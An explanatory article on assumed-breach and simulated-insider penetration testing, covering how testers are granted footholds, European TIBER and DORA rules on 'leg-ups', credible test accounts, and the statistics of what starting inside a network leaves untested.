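# Assumed-Breach and Simulated-Insider Methods in Penetration Testing

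## What is an assumed-breach test?

An assumed-breach test is an authorised attack on an organisation's computer systems that begins with the attackers already inside. The organisation hires testers, or uses its own, and gives them access that a real intruder would first have to gain, such as a working computer or an employee's account. Security professionals call this initial access a foothold. From there the testers try to reach something valuable, and the organisation learns how far an intruder could get and whether anyone would notice.

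Suppose an insurance company keeps medical files in a protected store that only its claims staff can open. It gives two testers the laptop and login of an ordinary employee in another department and asks them to get at the files. The testers log in as that employee and start looking around, without first having to trick anyone into opening an attachment or find a hole in the company's website. In *Internal Penetration Test*, the security firm Secureworks' description of one of its services, the client similarly supplies a Windows machine that belongs to the company network and an account typical of some job. It suggests file shares, among other systems, as targets.

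### The stages of an intrusion

Laying out a whole attack shows what the insurer has skipped. The usual vocabulary comes from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. ATT&CK sorts behaviour by the attacker's aim at the time. CyberArk, a security vendor, counts 14 such aims in one version of the catalogue, and IBM's *MITRE ATT&CK framework* explains that they correspond closely to the phases of an attack. Four of them matter most here.

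- **Initial access** is getting into the network at all. A criminal attacking the insurer might manage it with a deceptive email, a stolen password or a flaw in a web server. The two testers got it for nothing.
- **Privilege escalation** is gaining more permissions than the account or machine at hand allows. The borrowed login can't open the medical files, so the testers look for one that can. Passwords that developers have left in program code are a favourite of real attackers and of Microsoft's own testers alike, as Microsoft wrote when it described a team it had set up to fix such problems.
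- **Lateral movement** is going from one compromised system or account to others, for instance from the laptop to a server that the file store trusts.
- **Exfiltration** is moving the stolen data out of the organisation. Testers can do this without exposing anyone: Microsoft's in-house attackers took the company's internal data and fake data, never customers' data, according to iTnews' *At Microsoft, red and blue hacker teams battle to control infrastructure*.

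Real attacks are less orderly than the list. Escalation and lateral movement tend to alternate, because each new machine may hold a password that gives access to more machines. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a rulebook for testing banks and other financial firms, groups the steps into three phases called "in", "through" and "out", and an assumed-breach test skips the "in" phase.

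### Four kinds of test

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to find and use weaknesses in a system, usually as many as possible. An external test starts outside the organisation, normally on the Internet. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a 2008 manual from the US standards institute NIST, describes testers starting with public records and then probing whatever servers they can reach. In *Assumed Breach*, an account of the method from the testing firm TrustedSec, Jason Lang (2024) writes that external testers typically get a list of addresses and no passwords. Such a test may never get beyond initial access.

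An internal penetration test starts behind the outer defences. Lang says the testing firm commonly posts a small computer to the client, somebody plugs it in, and the testers work through it from their own office. Rapid7, another testing company, also mentions inviting the tester on site or opening a remote connection. The aim is still coverage, so the testers go after as many systems as they can as quickly as possible and record every route they find to higher privileges. NIST advises running the external test first if the same people will do both, since otherwise they would attack from outside with knowledge an outsider wouldn't have.

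A full red team exercise has a different purpose, which is to imitate a particular adversary pursuing a goal, usually without the defenders' knowledge. The ECB's version runs on live systems and uses at least three scenarios, most of them based on intelligence about who might attack the firm. The testers have at least 12 weeks to capture "flags", which are targets agreed beforehand. Because the exercise is expensive, the ECB expects a firm to go through it about once every three years. It tests people and procedures as well as machines, whereas a penetration test often looks at one system in isolation.

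The assumed-breach test borrows from both. Lang calls penetration testing "coverage-based" and assumed-breach testing "scenario-based", meaning that the testers act out one kind of compromise, such as a stolen laptop or an employee who fell for a fraudulent email, and see what an attacker could do from there. TrustedSec's minimum durations for such tests range from one to three weeks.

| Test | Where it begins | What the testers are after | Do the defenders know? |
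|---|---|---|---|
| External penetration test | Before initial access | Weaknesses visible from outside | Usually |
| Internal penetration test | On the internal network | As many weaknesses and routes as possible | Usually |
| Full red team exercise | Usually before initial access | Agreed flags, by any permitted route | No, apart from a few managers of the test |
| Assumed-breach test | After initial access, with a granted foothold | A goal that fits the scenario | Depends on the test |

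Testing firms disagree on whether an assumed-breach test differs from an internal penetration test. Wolf & Company uses the first name for its internal test, and its *Assumed Breach?* calls the second a "legacy" term for the same service. PurpleSec's *External Vs Internal Penetration Testing* also equates the two. Secureworks sells a test that starts with a laptop and login as an internal penetration test. Breach Craft's *Assumed Breach Testing* distinguishes them by starting point. In an internal test, the testers have a network connection but no credentials and must find a foothold, while in an assumed-breach test the client gives them one. The distinction is blurred, however, because Breach Craft's list of things a client might provide includes physical access to place a network device, which gives the testers a connection but not necessarily any credentials.

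Lang asks whether an internal test already does what an assumed-breach test does, and answers "Yes. Kind of." NIST's 2008 manual supports the "yes", since its internal testers often receive an ordinary user's access and sometimes an administrator's. Assumed-breach testing also overlaps with red teaming. SpecterOps, a firm that specialises in such work, explains in *How We Think about Red Teaming* (2026) that it starts every red team engagement from an assumed breach, and its penetration tests too.

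Much of this disagreement comes from using one label for both what the testers start with and what they are trying to find out. From here on, "assumed-breach test" describes only what they start with. It means any test planned from the outset to begin with a granted foothold, whatever the seller calls it and whether or not the defenders know. Internal penetration tests and red team exercises therefore both count if they begin with an employee's login. A bare network connection counts only if the plan treats it as the intruder's own first position, such as a device that a burglar has hidden in an office, and not if it merely gives the testers somewhere to work from.

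### Who knows

SpecterOps distinguishes penetration tests from red team exercises by evasion and secrecy. Its penetration testers don't try to avoid detection, because that would slow the search for weaknesses. A red team exercise tests whether the client's defenders would catch a real attacker, so the team hides and the defenders get no warning.

The defenders are the blue team. The ECB applies the term to everyone at the tested firm and its suppliers who doesn't know about the exercise. Microsoft, which employs full-time red and blue teams for its cloud services, doesn't tell the blue team when an attack will come or what form it will take. John Walton, then in charge of security for Office 365, told the conference that iTnews covered that the blue team has to treat any intrusion it spots as real until it can trace it to colleagues.

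The control team is the small group of people in the organisation who know about the test and manage it. They must be able to stop the test and to tell the staged attack from a genuine one that happens in the same week. The European Commission (2025) uses the term in its rules on compulsory tests for financial firms. Older documents use "white team", which NIST's glossary entry *White Team* defines as either the referees of a war game or a small group with advance knowledge of an unannounced red team. Only the second group corresponds to a control team. The control team can also give the red team a leg-up, meaning help past a point where it is stuck. A red team exercise that needs a leg-up to get inside is still not an assumed-breach test, because it was planned to start from outside.

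An assumed-breach test can run openly or in secret. NIST wrote in 2008 that open tests cost less, carry less risk and are more common, but that secret tests give a better picture of everyday security because administrators are not on their guard. An assumed-breach test is never completely secret, though, because whoever prepares the tester's access, such as the laptop and account at the insurer, knows about the test.

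### The principle and the method

"Assume breach" is also a principle for designing defences, and its early uses had little to do with how a test should start. Microsoft defines it as treating applications, services, identities and networks, including internal ones, as insecure and already compromised, which an organisation can do without hiring testers. The post *Visibility* (2008) appeared on a security practitioner's blog named after the idea. In May of that year, the blog's writer gave the example of encrypting traffic inside the company network before worrying about traffic on the Internet, because an intruder who is already inside is well placed to listen. The writer credited the phrase "assume the breach" to mentors in the field, so it was in use before 2009, when Microsoft says its own strategy began.

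Debora Plunkett, who led the part of the US National Security Agency that protects government networks, made much the same point in December 2010. She told a forum that "we have to build our systems on the assumption that adversaries will get in", as Fox News reported. Rash (2010), in *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step*, observed that this was hardly new to people who built layered defences.

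Microsoft did connect the principle to testing. On 11 November 2014 it announced a white paper on how its red team simulated breaches of Azure and Office 365, and *Updated Microsoft Cloud Red Team White Paper* (Shinder, 2016) described the company's war games as a way to evaluate its "Assume Breach readiness". Microsoft assumed a breach when it planned its defences, but the attackers in those games did not start with access. The red team that Walton described had to find and exploit a way in before it could plant back doors and gather passwords.

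Testers were given access at the start of a test for years before the practice was called "assumed breach". In 2008, NIST described internal testers who could play either a trusted insider or an attacker who had already got past the perimeter, but it did not use the phrase. By August 2023, TrustedSec was using the name for the method, advertising *Assumed Breach 101* (Lang, 2023), on how to plan an "Assumed Breach Assessment".

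Lang's later essay gives one account of why red teams adopted assumed-breach testing. For years, he recalls, testers with well-known tools could often control a client's entire Windows network by lunchtime. Then defenders began to collect and study their internal logs, and companies bought endpoint detection and response software, which monitors how programs behave on each machine as well as looking for known viruses. Red teams began to get caught. They first responded by working more slowly to avoid detection, and some clients paid for exercises that lasted months. But the new software was also learning over weeks and months what normal activity looked like, so this became less effective. Starting inside the network let red teams deliver something useful at a price more clients could afford.

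This is one practitioner's recollection, on the website of a company that sells the service, and it fits clients with good endpoint software best. Still, other sellers point to the same pressure. Wolf & Company says the name comes from how long entry can take, and SpecterOps warns that getting in can take up much of an engagement before the testers reach the questions the company considers most important.

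### Stolen access and an insider's own access

The insurer's laptop could represent two different people. One is an outsider who has taken over an employee's access. MITRE's *Valid Accounts*, the ATT&CK entry on this technique, covers attackers who obtain the credentials of existing accounts and sometimes avoid malicious software because legitimate access makes them harder to detect. The login system treats this person as the employee, but the outsider still has to work out where the files are, who can open them and what a normal working day on that machine looks like.

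The other person is the employee, who already has initial access because the organisation granted it on the first day of work. An insider may not need the middle stages of the attack either. If a claims handler at the insurer decides to steal medical files, the handler can open them just as the job requires, so the theft consists almost entirely of exfiltration. Some attacks involve both an insider and an outsider. For example, Wolf & Company's list of ways in includes an insider who sells access to an outsider, who then carries out the rest of the attack.

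A simulated insider is a tester, or a cooperating employee, who plays a member of staff acting against the organisation. Testing firms rarely give this role its own starting scenario. Lang's 2024 essay sets out seven starting scenarios and matches each to the threats it can represent. Six of them are matched to the "disgruntled worker", but each of those six also represents some outside attacker. In "Network Pivot", for example, a real employee lets the testers control a machine remotely, and Lang describes the result as what an attacker might achieve by deceiving that employee. The scenario closest to an insider's own position starts with a developer's laptop and privileges, but Lang also lists it under credential abuse.

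## What are testers given, and how is it handed over?

The insurer that lent its testers a laptop and a login could have given them much less, such as the name of the server that holds the medical files, or much more, such as an administrator's account. It could also have waited to see whether they got in by themselves. The most detailed public rules on these choices come from European finance, where central banks and other authorities oversee red team exercises at banks, insurers and trading venues.

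The *TIBER-NO Leg-Up Guidance* (2023) from Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, is the most practical of these documents. TIBER-NO is the Norwegian version of the ECB's rulebook, TIBER-EU. According to the bank's index of current documents, *TIBER Framework and Guides*, the leg-up guidance is now available only by e-mail request, so testers may be using a later version than that of May 2023. The bank's newer public guides repeat its main points.

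### From a hint to an administrator's account

Information is the smallest kind of help testers are given. Norges Bank lists as examples the software a firm uses, its security controls and the machines on a large internal network that are worth attacking. The testers would find these themselves with enough time, so the control team only saves them the search. Some information is close to access, however, such as a password. Systems usually store passwords in a scrambled form called a hash, and testers who have stolen a hash can try to work out the password. If they fail, but the control team thinks an attacker with more time and computing power would succeed, it can tell them the password.

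An ordinary employee's account gives testers more access, because it takes them past the outer defences. They also need a device to use it from, so the control team may have to send a laptop and perhaps a token for the second login step.

Testers can be given a physical or virtual laptop. To simulate a theft, the control team can post them a locked laptop and leave them to get past the lock. The team can also plug an implant into the network. This small computer communicates with the testers over a mobile connection and gives them a position on the network, but not a user's identity.

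Someone inside the firm can also run the testers' program knowingly. Norges Bank calls this person an "accomplice clicker", because he or she does on purpose what the victim of a fraudulent email does by mistake. How much access the testers gain depends on whose computer it is. They may gain none, for instance if security software stops the program.

A high-privilege account is the most access testers are given. Norges Bank allows it when testers have started from an ordinary account and failed to gain more permissions. Some scenarios also start with a high-privilege account, such as an attack through a supplier that already has wide access to the firm's systems. These accounts are harder to create than ordinary ones, and if the control team can't create one, it may hand over the credentials of an existing account.

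Norges Bank sorts this help into three types: information, access and assistance. Assistance means doing a physical task for the testers, such as plugging in the implant. The types overlap, and the bank describes the accomplice clicker as assistance in one place and as access in another. The bank wants control teams to try information before access. *Leg-ups in TIBER testing*, a field guide from the security firm mnemonic by people who carry out such tests, puts assistance between information and access and recommends the smallest help that gets the scenario moving again.

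One of the firm's own tests shows why the size of the grant matters. The testers had taken control of a Windows server where certain powerful administrators occasionally logged in, and wanted to take over one administrator's session. Waiting for that person could have taken too long, so the control team found another administrator with exactly the same group memberships, who logged in to the server. The testers then stole the ticket that Windows had issued to prove this administrator's identity, and used it to continue the attack. Handing over a password would have been simpler, but mnemonic points out that stealing and reusing a ticket leaves traces that a password does not, so the blue team still had something to detect.

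### Why attackers need help

Norges Bank accepts three reasons for a leg-up, all of them differences between a red team and the attacker it imitates.

Time is the most common constraint in the bank's examples. mnemonic estimates that an advanced attacker has between six months and two years, while a red team has four to six weeks for each scenario. Testers may also have fewer resources. A state can rent computing power to crack passwords or buy details of a software flaw that nobody has fixed, which a testing firm on a fixed budget often can't afford.

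The remaining reason is ethical. A burglar might set off a fire alarm to empty a building, and criminals send fraudulent emails about deaths or epidemics because people open them. Red teams are not allowed to use these methods, so the control team can give them help to make up for the success the methods would have brought.

The firm mnemonic also cites operational and IT risk as a reason to give testers access. A real attacker might reset the password of an important account to take it over, without caring what stops working. If a red team needs such an account, the control team may prefer to supply the existing password. The firm treats this as a last resort.

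Each of these reasons also limits what the control team should give. The ECB says a firm should hand over information in advance only if an advanced attacker could have obtained it with more time and no moral, ethical or legal constraints. It adds that, in its experience, firms learn more from a test when they share more. The condition is hard to check, though, because it concerns a hypothetical attack.

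In the largest leg-up that mnemonic describes, its testers were imitating a group that breaks into web servers and installs a web shell, a small program for issuing commands to the server. They spent weeks on the few suitable servers and found no way in. The control team told them about some file paths, but these did not help. The testers then asked the control team to install a web shell for them, arguing that threat intelligence and past incidents showed comparable attackers succeeding in this way. The authority overseeing the test agreed. But those incidents happened at other organisations, so they could not show that this one's servers had a flaw to exploit. The firm concedes that it gave up some realism, and says this is about as far as it is willing to go. The organisation did find out how it would cope with an intruder on its web server, which it would not have learned from more weeks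 of failed attempts.

### The European rules

Many large financial firms in the EU must undergo these exercises under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed requirements, and TIBER-EU explains how to meet them. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), written for the large banks that the ECB supervises, states that only DORA and the Commission's standards are legally binding. They take precedence over TIBER-EU.

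Before testing starts, the red team writes a plan that divides each scenario's time into at least the "in", "through" and "out" phases, where "out" means leaving the firm's systems. Sources differ on which phase includes capturing the target. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) puts it under "through", while mnemonic treats information about the target systems as help for the "out" phase.

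The 12-week minimum covers active testing, not writing the plan or the report. Norges Bank's *TIBER-NO Operational Guide* (2025) allows at least 16 weeks in total, including four for preparation. Scenarios may run one after another or side by side, so a test with the minimum of three scenarios does not necessarily give each one 12 weeks.

In the plan, the testers also list the help ("leg-ups") they might need on each route they expect to take, and the deadline for providing it. The ECB wants them to add who will grant each leg-up and what procedure activates it. The control team and the authority both approve the plan.

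The European Commission's binding rules on approval are slightly looser than those in TIBER. They require the control team to provide leg-ups in good time on the basis of the approved plan. If the testers need a leg-up that isn't in the plan, or a different version of one that is, the control team and the test managers (the authority's employees who oversee the test) must approve the change. Under TIBER-EU, the control team and the test manager approve all leg-ups. Norges Bank specifies that both must approve each one before the red team receives it, so in Norway even a leg-up in the plan needs separate approval.

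The control team must record the help, or "leg-ups", it gives testers. Norges Bank asks for each entry to include an identifier, a short description, the type of help, the scenario, the reason, what the leg-up compensates for, any condition for using it and the date of the request. The control team also logs when it activates the leg-up. Using the same leg-up in two scenarios is discouraged in Norway, and mnemonic treats leg-ups as separate for each scenario even when they are identical.

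After the test, the red team's report and the summary that the firm sends to the authority must both list the leg-ups the team received. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) calls for them in both the report's plain-language summary for senior managers and its detailed account of each scenario. A board member who reads only the plain-language summary should therefore learn that the testers had help. The European Commission does not require leg-ups to be listed in the attestation, the certificate that the authority issues once the firm has completed the test, so someone who sees only the certificate may not be able to tell whether the red team got in by itself.

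If the test cannot otherwise continue, the control team may bring in the blue team and continue it as a joint exercise, provided the authority approves beforehand. In a version called "catch-and-release", the testers resume their attack after the defenders detect them. Time spent on the joint exercise counts towards the 12-week minimum, even though the defenders know about that part of the test.

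### Starting inside and getting help midway

A red team that receives an employee's login in week six may have exactly the same access as an assumed-breach team had on the first day. But the red team has already spent five weeks attacking the outer defences, during which the blue team had the chance to notice, and the report can describe what failed. A test planned to start inside produces no such evidence about the outer defences.

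The official documents differ on whether access given at the start of a test counts as a "leg-up". Norges Bank uses the term for both this access and help given later, and mentions insider scenarios as a reason to prepare an account well before the test. The European Commission defines a leg-up as help for testers who cannot advance on their own and have no other reasonable alternative. A login that testers receive on the first day does not fit this definition because they are not yet stuck.

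The Commission has no separate rule for tests that begin inside. The red team's plan must list the prerequisites for each route, and these could presumably include a planned foothold. But this would fit poorly with the Commission's call for "end-to-end" threat scenarios and the ECB's expectation that testers complete the "in", "through" and "out" phases of each one. Norges Bank, by contrast, acknowledges that granting access usually skips the "in" phase and makes the test more like an insider scenario, but considers such scenarios "no less valid" than attacks from outside. A firm that wanted to begin a scenario inside would probably have to agree this with the authority when it submits the plan.

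Deadlines make the distinction less sharp in practice. Norges Bank's *TIBER-NO Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2026) says that testers often put disproportionate effort into the outer defences, which are relatively good, and too little into what comes afterwards. It suggests fixing a date for leg-ups that save time. The ECB likewise expects the control team to provide the planned leg-up if the testers need it at a milestone's deadline. In mnemonic's examples, the testers had to search for the target system for a week before receiving its address, and to attack from outside for two weeks before receiving the web shell. With such a deadline, the testers still get a real chance to break in first, and everyone knows from the outset that the test will continue inside by a certain date.

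### One leg-up in full

An appendix to Norges Bank's guidance includes a table of sample leg-ups. The entry for the accomplice clicker contains the following, in slightly simplified wording.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Code | LU-A-03, the third leg-up for scenario A |
| Leg-up | Accomplice clicker |
| Reason | Saving time; ethical limits |
| Type | Access |
| What it compensates for | Some employee would fall for a fraudulent email eventually, and a real attacker has fewer scruples, or none |
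| What must have happened first | Repeated fraudulent emails have failed because too few employees responded, not because a technical control stopped them |

Suppose the insurer's red team sends four rounds of emails with an attachment, and no employee opens it. This meets the condition. Once the control team and the test manager agree, a member of the control team opens the attachment on a work computer, which puts the testers in the same position as if an employee had opened it.

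If several employees do open the attachment but security software blocks the program inside it, the testers don't qualify for this leg-up. They have to write a better program or find another way in. The condition prevents the control team from covering up a success of the firm's technical defences.

The firm's employees get less credit. They too stopped the attack if they ignored or reported every email, but the entry is based on the assumption that one of them would eventually have fallen for one. This is plausible for a firm with thousands of employees and a patient attacker. Norges Bank gives no figures to support this, and a small firm with well-trained staff could fairly object.

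Other entries in the table have different conditions. Testers who have repeatedly failed to evade the firm's endpoint detection software may be told its name and version. Here the help is given because a defence worked. It is also much smaller, since the testers still have to get past the software. Testers who are already inside but have only a very slow connection, because more traffic would raise an alarm, can receive a second connection. It must start from a similar point in the network and must not give access to anything they couldn't have reached from the first.

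The entry for planting a device compensates for the red team not having recruited an insider to do the job. Its condition is met if the red team cannot carry out the scenario within its ethical limits or its resources. The red team does not have to make an attempt, such as trying to bribe an employee, before the control team plugs in the device.

### Making a test account believable

The test works only if the blue team can't recognise the testers' account. Norges Bank describes two ways an odd account can distort a test's results. The defenders may suspect a red team exercise and watch the account especially closely. The testers are then more likely to be detected than a real intruder using an ordinary employee's account, and the firm's defences look better than they are. The defenders may also take it for a harmless testing account and pay it less attention than usual, which makes the defences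 look worse than they are.

The remedy is for the control team to create the account through the firm's usual procedure, with a suitable department, a manager and the group memberships that go with the job. This takes time, and in some advanced scenarios the firm may have to hire a tester as an employee. Norges Bank advises control teams to create several accounts with different levels of access before the test and to work out how the testers will log in to them.

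Names are a typical source of mistakes. Some control teams have opened accounts in the testers' real names, so the blue team can find out with a brief Internet search that these people work in IT security. Norges Bank recommends using common, invented names and checking them on sites such as LinkedIn, in case a real security specialist has the same name. The testing firm's name must not appear anywhere in the paperwork. mnemonic also warns against labels such as "Test Account".

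If a test needs several accounts and the same person requests them all on the same afternoon, a defender who discovers one can find the rest by searching for similar ones. The control team should therefore have different people request them, at different times and for different departments. Hardware deliveries can also reveal the test. Control teams have had equipment sent to the testing firm under the firm's own name. Norges Bank suggests using the invented employee's name and an address that nobody can connect with the firm.

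Even a carefully made new account has no history of use. In 2023 Norges Bank suggested reactivating the account of someone who had just left, and its *TIBER-NO Risk Management Guidance* (2026) develops the idea. When a consultant finishes an assignment, the control team can keep the consultant's laptop and account for the test. The laptop already has a record of normal traffic and of the shared folders its user visited, so it resembles one that a real attacker might take over. The bank does not discuss the risk that a colleague who knows the consultant has left might wonder why the account is still active.

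Norges Bank wants control teams to start preparing as soon as they know the scenarios, so that accounts, computers and servers have time to build up credibility. If the blue team later detects the attack, it will be harder for them to tell that it is a test.

Sometimes a real employee takes part under their own account. This solves the credibility problem but puts the employee at risk, because a blue team that traces the attack to the account may suspect them of working against the firm. Norges Bank added this to its list of risks in April 2026. It advises agreeing in advance how to handle such a suspicion and always informing the employee's manager. After the test, the control team must also make sure someone closes the test accounts and resets the credentials, since a real intruder could use an abandoned account that still has access.

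### What the control team may not give

Norges Bank names three kinds of help to avoid, though it bans only one of them outright.

The control team may not switch off security controls, because that would weaken the firm's defences and the test would no longer reflect what the firm can do. A red team repeatedly stopped by endpoint software can therefore be told the product's name but cannot have it disabled.

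Testers also may not be given direct access to a flag, because the firm would then have nothing more to learn from the scenario. Norges Bank makes an exception for intermediate or less valuable flags, such as a particular set of credentials, since the testers still have work to do after receiving them.

The bank is also wary of granting critical accounts with high privileges, because a mistake could seriously disrupt the business. The control team may grant such an account if it knows the system well enough to guide the testers. If it doesn't, it can bring in a specialist who does. mnemonic describes a similar arrangement, in which a control team member who knows the target system guides the testers through the final phase.

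The rule about flags limits which insiders the testers can simulate. A claims handler at the insurer can open the medical files as part of the job. If the flag is to read those files, the control team cannot give the testers a claims handler's account, because they would capture the flag by logging in. It can give them that account if reading the files is only an intermediate flag and the final one is to get the files out of the company unnoticed. Norges Bank recommends at least one flag for each of the three phases, so a control team that follows this advice will already have one in the "out" phase.

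## What is gained and lost when testers do not have to break in?

Each piece of access that the control team gives the testers brings them closer to the target but leaves a defence untested. Whether this is worthwhile depends largely on how often the testers would have got in by themselves.

### More attempts at the inner defences

Suppose testers starting from the Internet must pass three barriers to steal the insurer's medical files. They have to get into the network, reach the server that holds the files, and get the files out past software that monitors outgoing traffic. They get in 30% of the time, and once inside they reach the server 50% of the time. The insurer has just bought the monitoring software and mainly wants to know whether it works.

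On average, six of 20 tests that start outside get in, and three of those reach the server and test the monitoring software. If the tests start from a foothold, ten of 20 reach that point, and if they start on the server, all 20 do.

| Where the 20 tests start | Attempts at entry | Attempts at reaching the server | Attempts at getting past the monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | 20 | 6 | 3 |
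| With a foothold | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| On the server | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Because no company buys 20 red team exercises, the starting point matters more. A single test from outside has a 15% chance of producing any information about the insurer's monitoring software, compared with 50% for a single test from a foothold. Even an exercise with three separate scenarios from outside would have only a 39% chance of producing any.

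The table also assumes that all tests cost the same, but a test that starts from outside either costs more or leaves less time for the later stages. Even teams that get in can run out of time. In 2022, a red team from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had a workable plan for reaching a second sensitive system when its time ran out (CISA, 2023).

To get the extra attempts, the insurer has to accept the zeros in the table. A test that starts on the server checks only one barrier and hardly resembles an attack. The insurer therefore has to choose between a realistic test, which follows an attack from beginning to end, and coverage of the later defences.

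Giving testers a leg-up if they have not broken in by a deadline makes the choice between starting outside and starting inside less stark. If all 20 tests start outside and the 14 that fail then receive a foothold, the insurer gets 20 attempts at entry, 20 at reaching the server and ten at the monitoring software. This takes longer than starting inside, because those 14 teams spend all the weeks set aside for entry before they receive a foothold.

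### What a granted foothold leaves out

The most obvious loss is evidence about how an attacker could get in. In a more recent assessment, CISA's red team (2024) got in through a web shell that another company's testers had left behind. The team was lucky to find it, but a criminal could have found it too, and testers who started with a borrowed laptop would have had no reason to look for it.

Breaking in also leaves signs that defenders can notice. An employee reports an odd email, a web server records a burst of strange requests, or security software deletes the attackers' first program before the second one works. None of this happens when the control team gives the testers a password. The blue team then has fewer clues than it would in a real attack, so a failure to detect the testers looks worse than it is.

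These early alarms have become more valuable to defenders. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and pass their access to others, who do the serious damage. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. The median time between the break-in and this hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher advises companies to treat routine malware alerts as signs that a second group is about to arrive. A test that begins with the second group already at work can't show whether the defenders would follow this advice.

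The control team can restore some of the detectable activity of a break-in by giving the testers access in a different way. If an accomplice opens the testers' attachment on a work computer, the security software can at least react to the program it runs.

The granted foothold may also be less useful than the one a real attacker would have. For one of its stealthier scenarios, TrustedSec refuses to start from a spare laptop with a generic account. Lang says attackers rely heavily on the traces of daily use to work out where they are. A real claims handler's computer has recent documents, saved connections and months of email, which an intruder can use to learn which server matters and who looks after it. On a fresh laptop, testers have to search the network for this information, which takes longer and is easier to spot.

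The testers' foothold is sometimes more reliable than a real intruder's. In the scenario Lang calls "Network Pivot", the client receives details of the testers' program and servers in advance so that its security software will let them through. This suits a test of what happens after a compromise, but a real intruder would have to get a program past the software and keep it running, and might lose the foothold within hours.

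Of these differences, missing alarms and approved programs make the test easier, while an empty laptop makes it harder. Nobody can therefore correct a result by assuming that assumed-breach tests are generally too easy or too hard, so the control team has to record what the foothold was like.

### Why successful intruders are not typical attackers

The insurer could try to fill the gap by multiplying an entry rate from one set of tests by an onward rate from another to estimate the chance of a complete theft. Models of attacks often do something similar. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025), for instance, includes a formula that multiplies the chances of success at each step along an attacker's path, "assuming stochastic independence", which means that success at one step doesn't make success at the next any more or less likely.

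This assumption fails if some attackers are better than others at everything. Suppose 1,000 attackers target companies like the insurer. Of these, 100 are skilled, with an 80% chance of getting in and a 70% chance of reaching their goal once inside. The other 900 are ordinary, with a 10% chance of success at each step.

| | Skilled | Ordinary | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
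| Get in | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Get in and reach their goal | 56 | 9 | 65 |

Of the 170 attackers who get in, 65 reach their goal, or 38%. Suppose instead that a control team hands all 1,000 the same foothold. Then 70 skilled and 90 ordinary attackers reach their goal, or 16%. The rate is lower, even though the foothold is the same, because no one has been filtered out. Having to break in stops most of the ordinary attackers, so nearly half of those who get in are skilled.

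If the insurer multiplies the average entry rate of 17% by the 16% it measured from granted footholds, it gets 2.7%. The true figure is 65 in 1,000, or 6.5%. In general, the overall rate equals the product of the two average rates plus their covariance, which measures how much attackers who are better than average at one step also tend to be better at the other. Here the covariance is 3.8 percentage points, more than half of the 6.5%.

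Reliability engineers had long asked how much two safeguards are worth together, and Littlewood and Strigini (2004) brought that question to computer security in *Redundancy and diversity in security*. They discuss what independence between layers of defence contributes. Two barriers that stop the same ordinary attackers and let through the same skilled ones provide much less protection than their separate pass rates suggest.

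The insurer can avoid the error by multiplying within each group before averaging. Skilled attackers succeed 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.7) and ordinary ones 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), and weighting these by group size gives 6.5% again. To do this, the insurer needs to know which attackers its testers resemble. A team of specialists is presumably close to the skilled group and would succeed from a granted foothold about 70% of the time, which is far from both 16% and 38%. The insurer also needs to know how many of its attackers are skilled. No penetration test can measure that, and threat intelligence can give only a rough idea.

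The filter works only if the attacker who breaks in also carries out the rest of the attack, which is not the case when access is handed over. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) describes brokers who package and sell stolen credentials, so that ransomware groups can buy access and concentrate on the later stages. If the 90 ordinary attackers in the example sold their footholds to skilled ones, skilled attackers would hold all 170 footholds, and 119 attacks would succeed instead of 65. An assumed-breach test represents such a buyer quite well, since neither the buyer nor the tester has to break in.

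### The "cheating" objection

An executive who reads that testers stole medical files using a laptop the company gave them may feel cheated. mnemonic expected this reaction to its borrowed web shell, and replies that the purpose of a test is to teach the organisation as much as possible, not to prove that the testers can find unknown software flaws. SpecterOps argues that breaches are "a matter of when, not if", and cites Michael Hayden, a former director of the US National Security Agency, as saying that anybody who really wants to get in will.

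This reply works only if real intruders end up somewhere like the granted foothold, and get in often enough that a company can assume a break-in. Two large annual reports on how intruders got in help check whether the footholds match. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) combines cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and investigation firms, over roughly the year ending in late 2025. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers the company's own investigations in 2025, and its shares for each way in are based only on the cases where Mandiant could identify one.

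| Way in | Verizon | Mandiant | A starting point that resembles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 31% | 32% | A server that faces the Internet |
| Fraudulent messages | 16% (phishing) | 6% (email only) | An employee's computer or account |
| Impersonation, often by phone | 6% (pretexting) | 11% (voice phishing) | An employee's account |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% | An employee's account |
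| A foothold that another attacker had won | Not listed | 10% | Whatever the other attacker left |
| An insider | Left out | 6% | The insider's own account |

The categories don't match exactly, and Verizon's main comparison of entry routes, based on 19,905 breaches, leaves out errors and the misuse of legitimate access. Small changes from year to year can also reflect changes in how breaches are counted. Stolen credentials lost first place in Verizon's figures for the first time in the report's 19 years, but Security Point Break (2026) attributes part of their decline to Verizon counting pretexting separately. Mandiant has ranked software flaws first for six years running.

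In both reports, software flaws nevertheless account for almost a third of cases, and the most common kind of assumed-breach test may not cover those attacks. The three flaws that Mandiant saw attackers use most often in 2025 were all in business software on Internet-facing servers. An intruder who exploits one controls a server, not an employee's laptop, and may already be close to valuable data. In one campaign, the attackers broke into companies' Oracle business software and later claimed to have stolen documents from it. A test that starts from a claims handler's laptop might not examine such a server.

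Starting from a laptop still represents many real intrusions. Phone calls, stolen credentials, fraudulent emails, and malicious or compromised websites (8%) together make up 34% of Mandiant's cases, about as much as software flaws alone. A company that can afford two starting points would do well to make one of them an Internet-facing server. mnemonic calls the consequences of a web shell on such a server an "often-unexplored area" of testing.

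Neither report can show how often intruders get in, because both start from cases where someone did. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if data reached an unauthorised party, and Mandiant investigates when a client has a problem. Judging whether a breach is only a matter of time also requires information about the companies where nothing happened.

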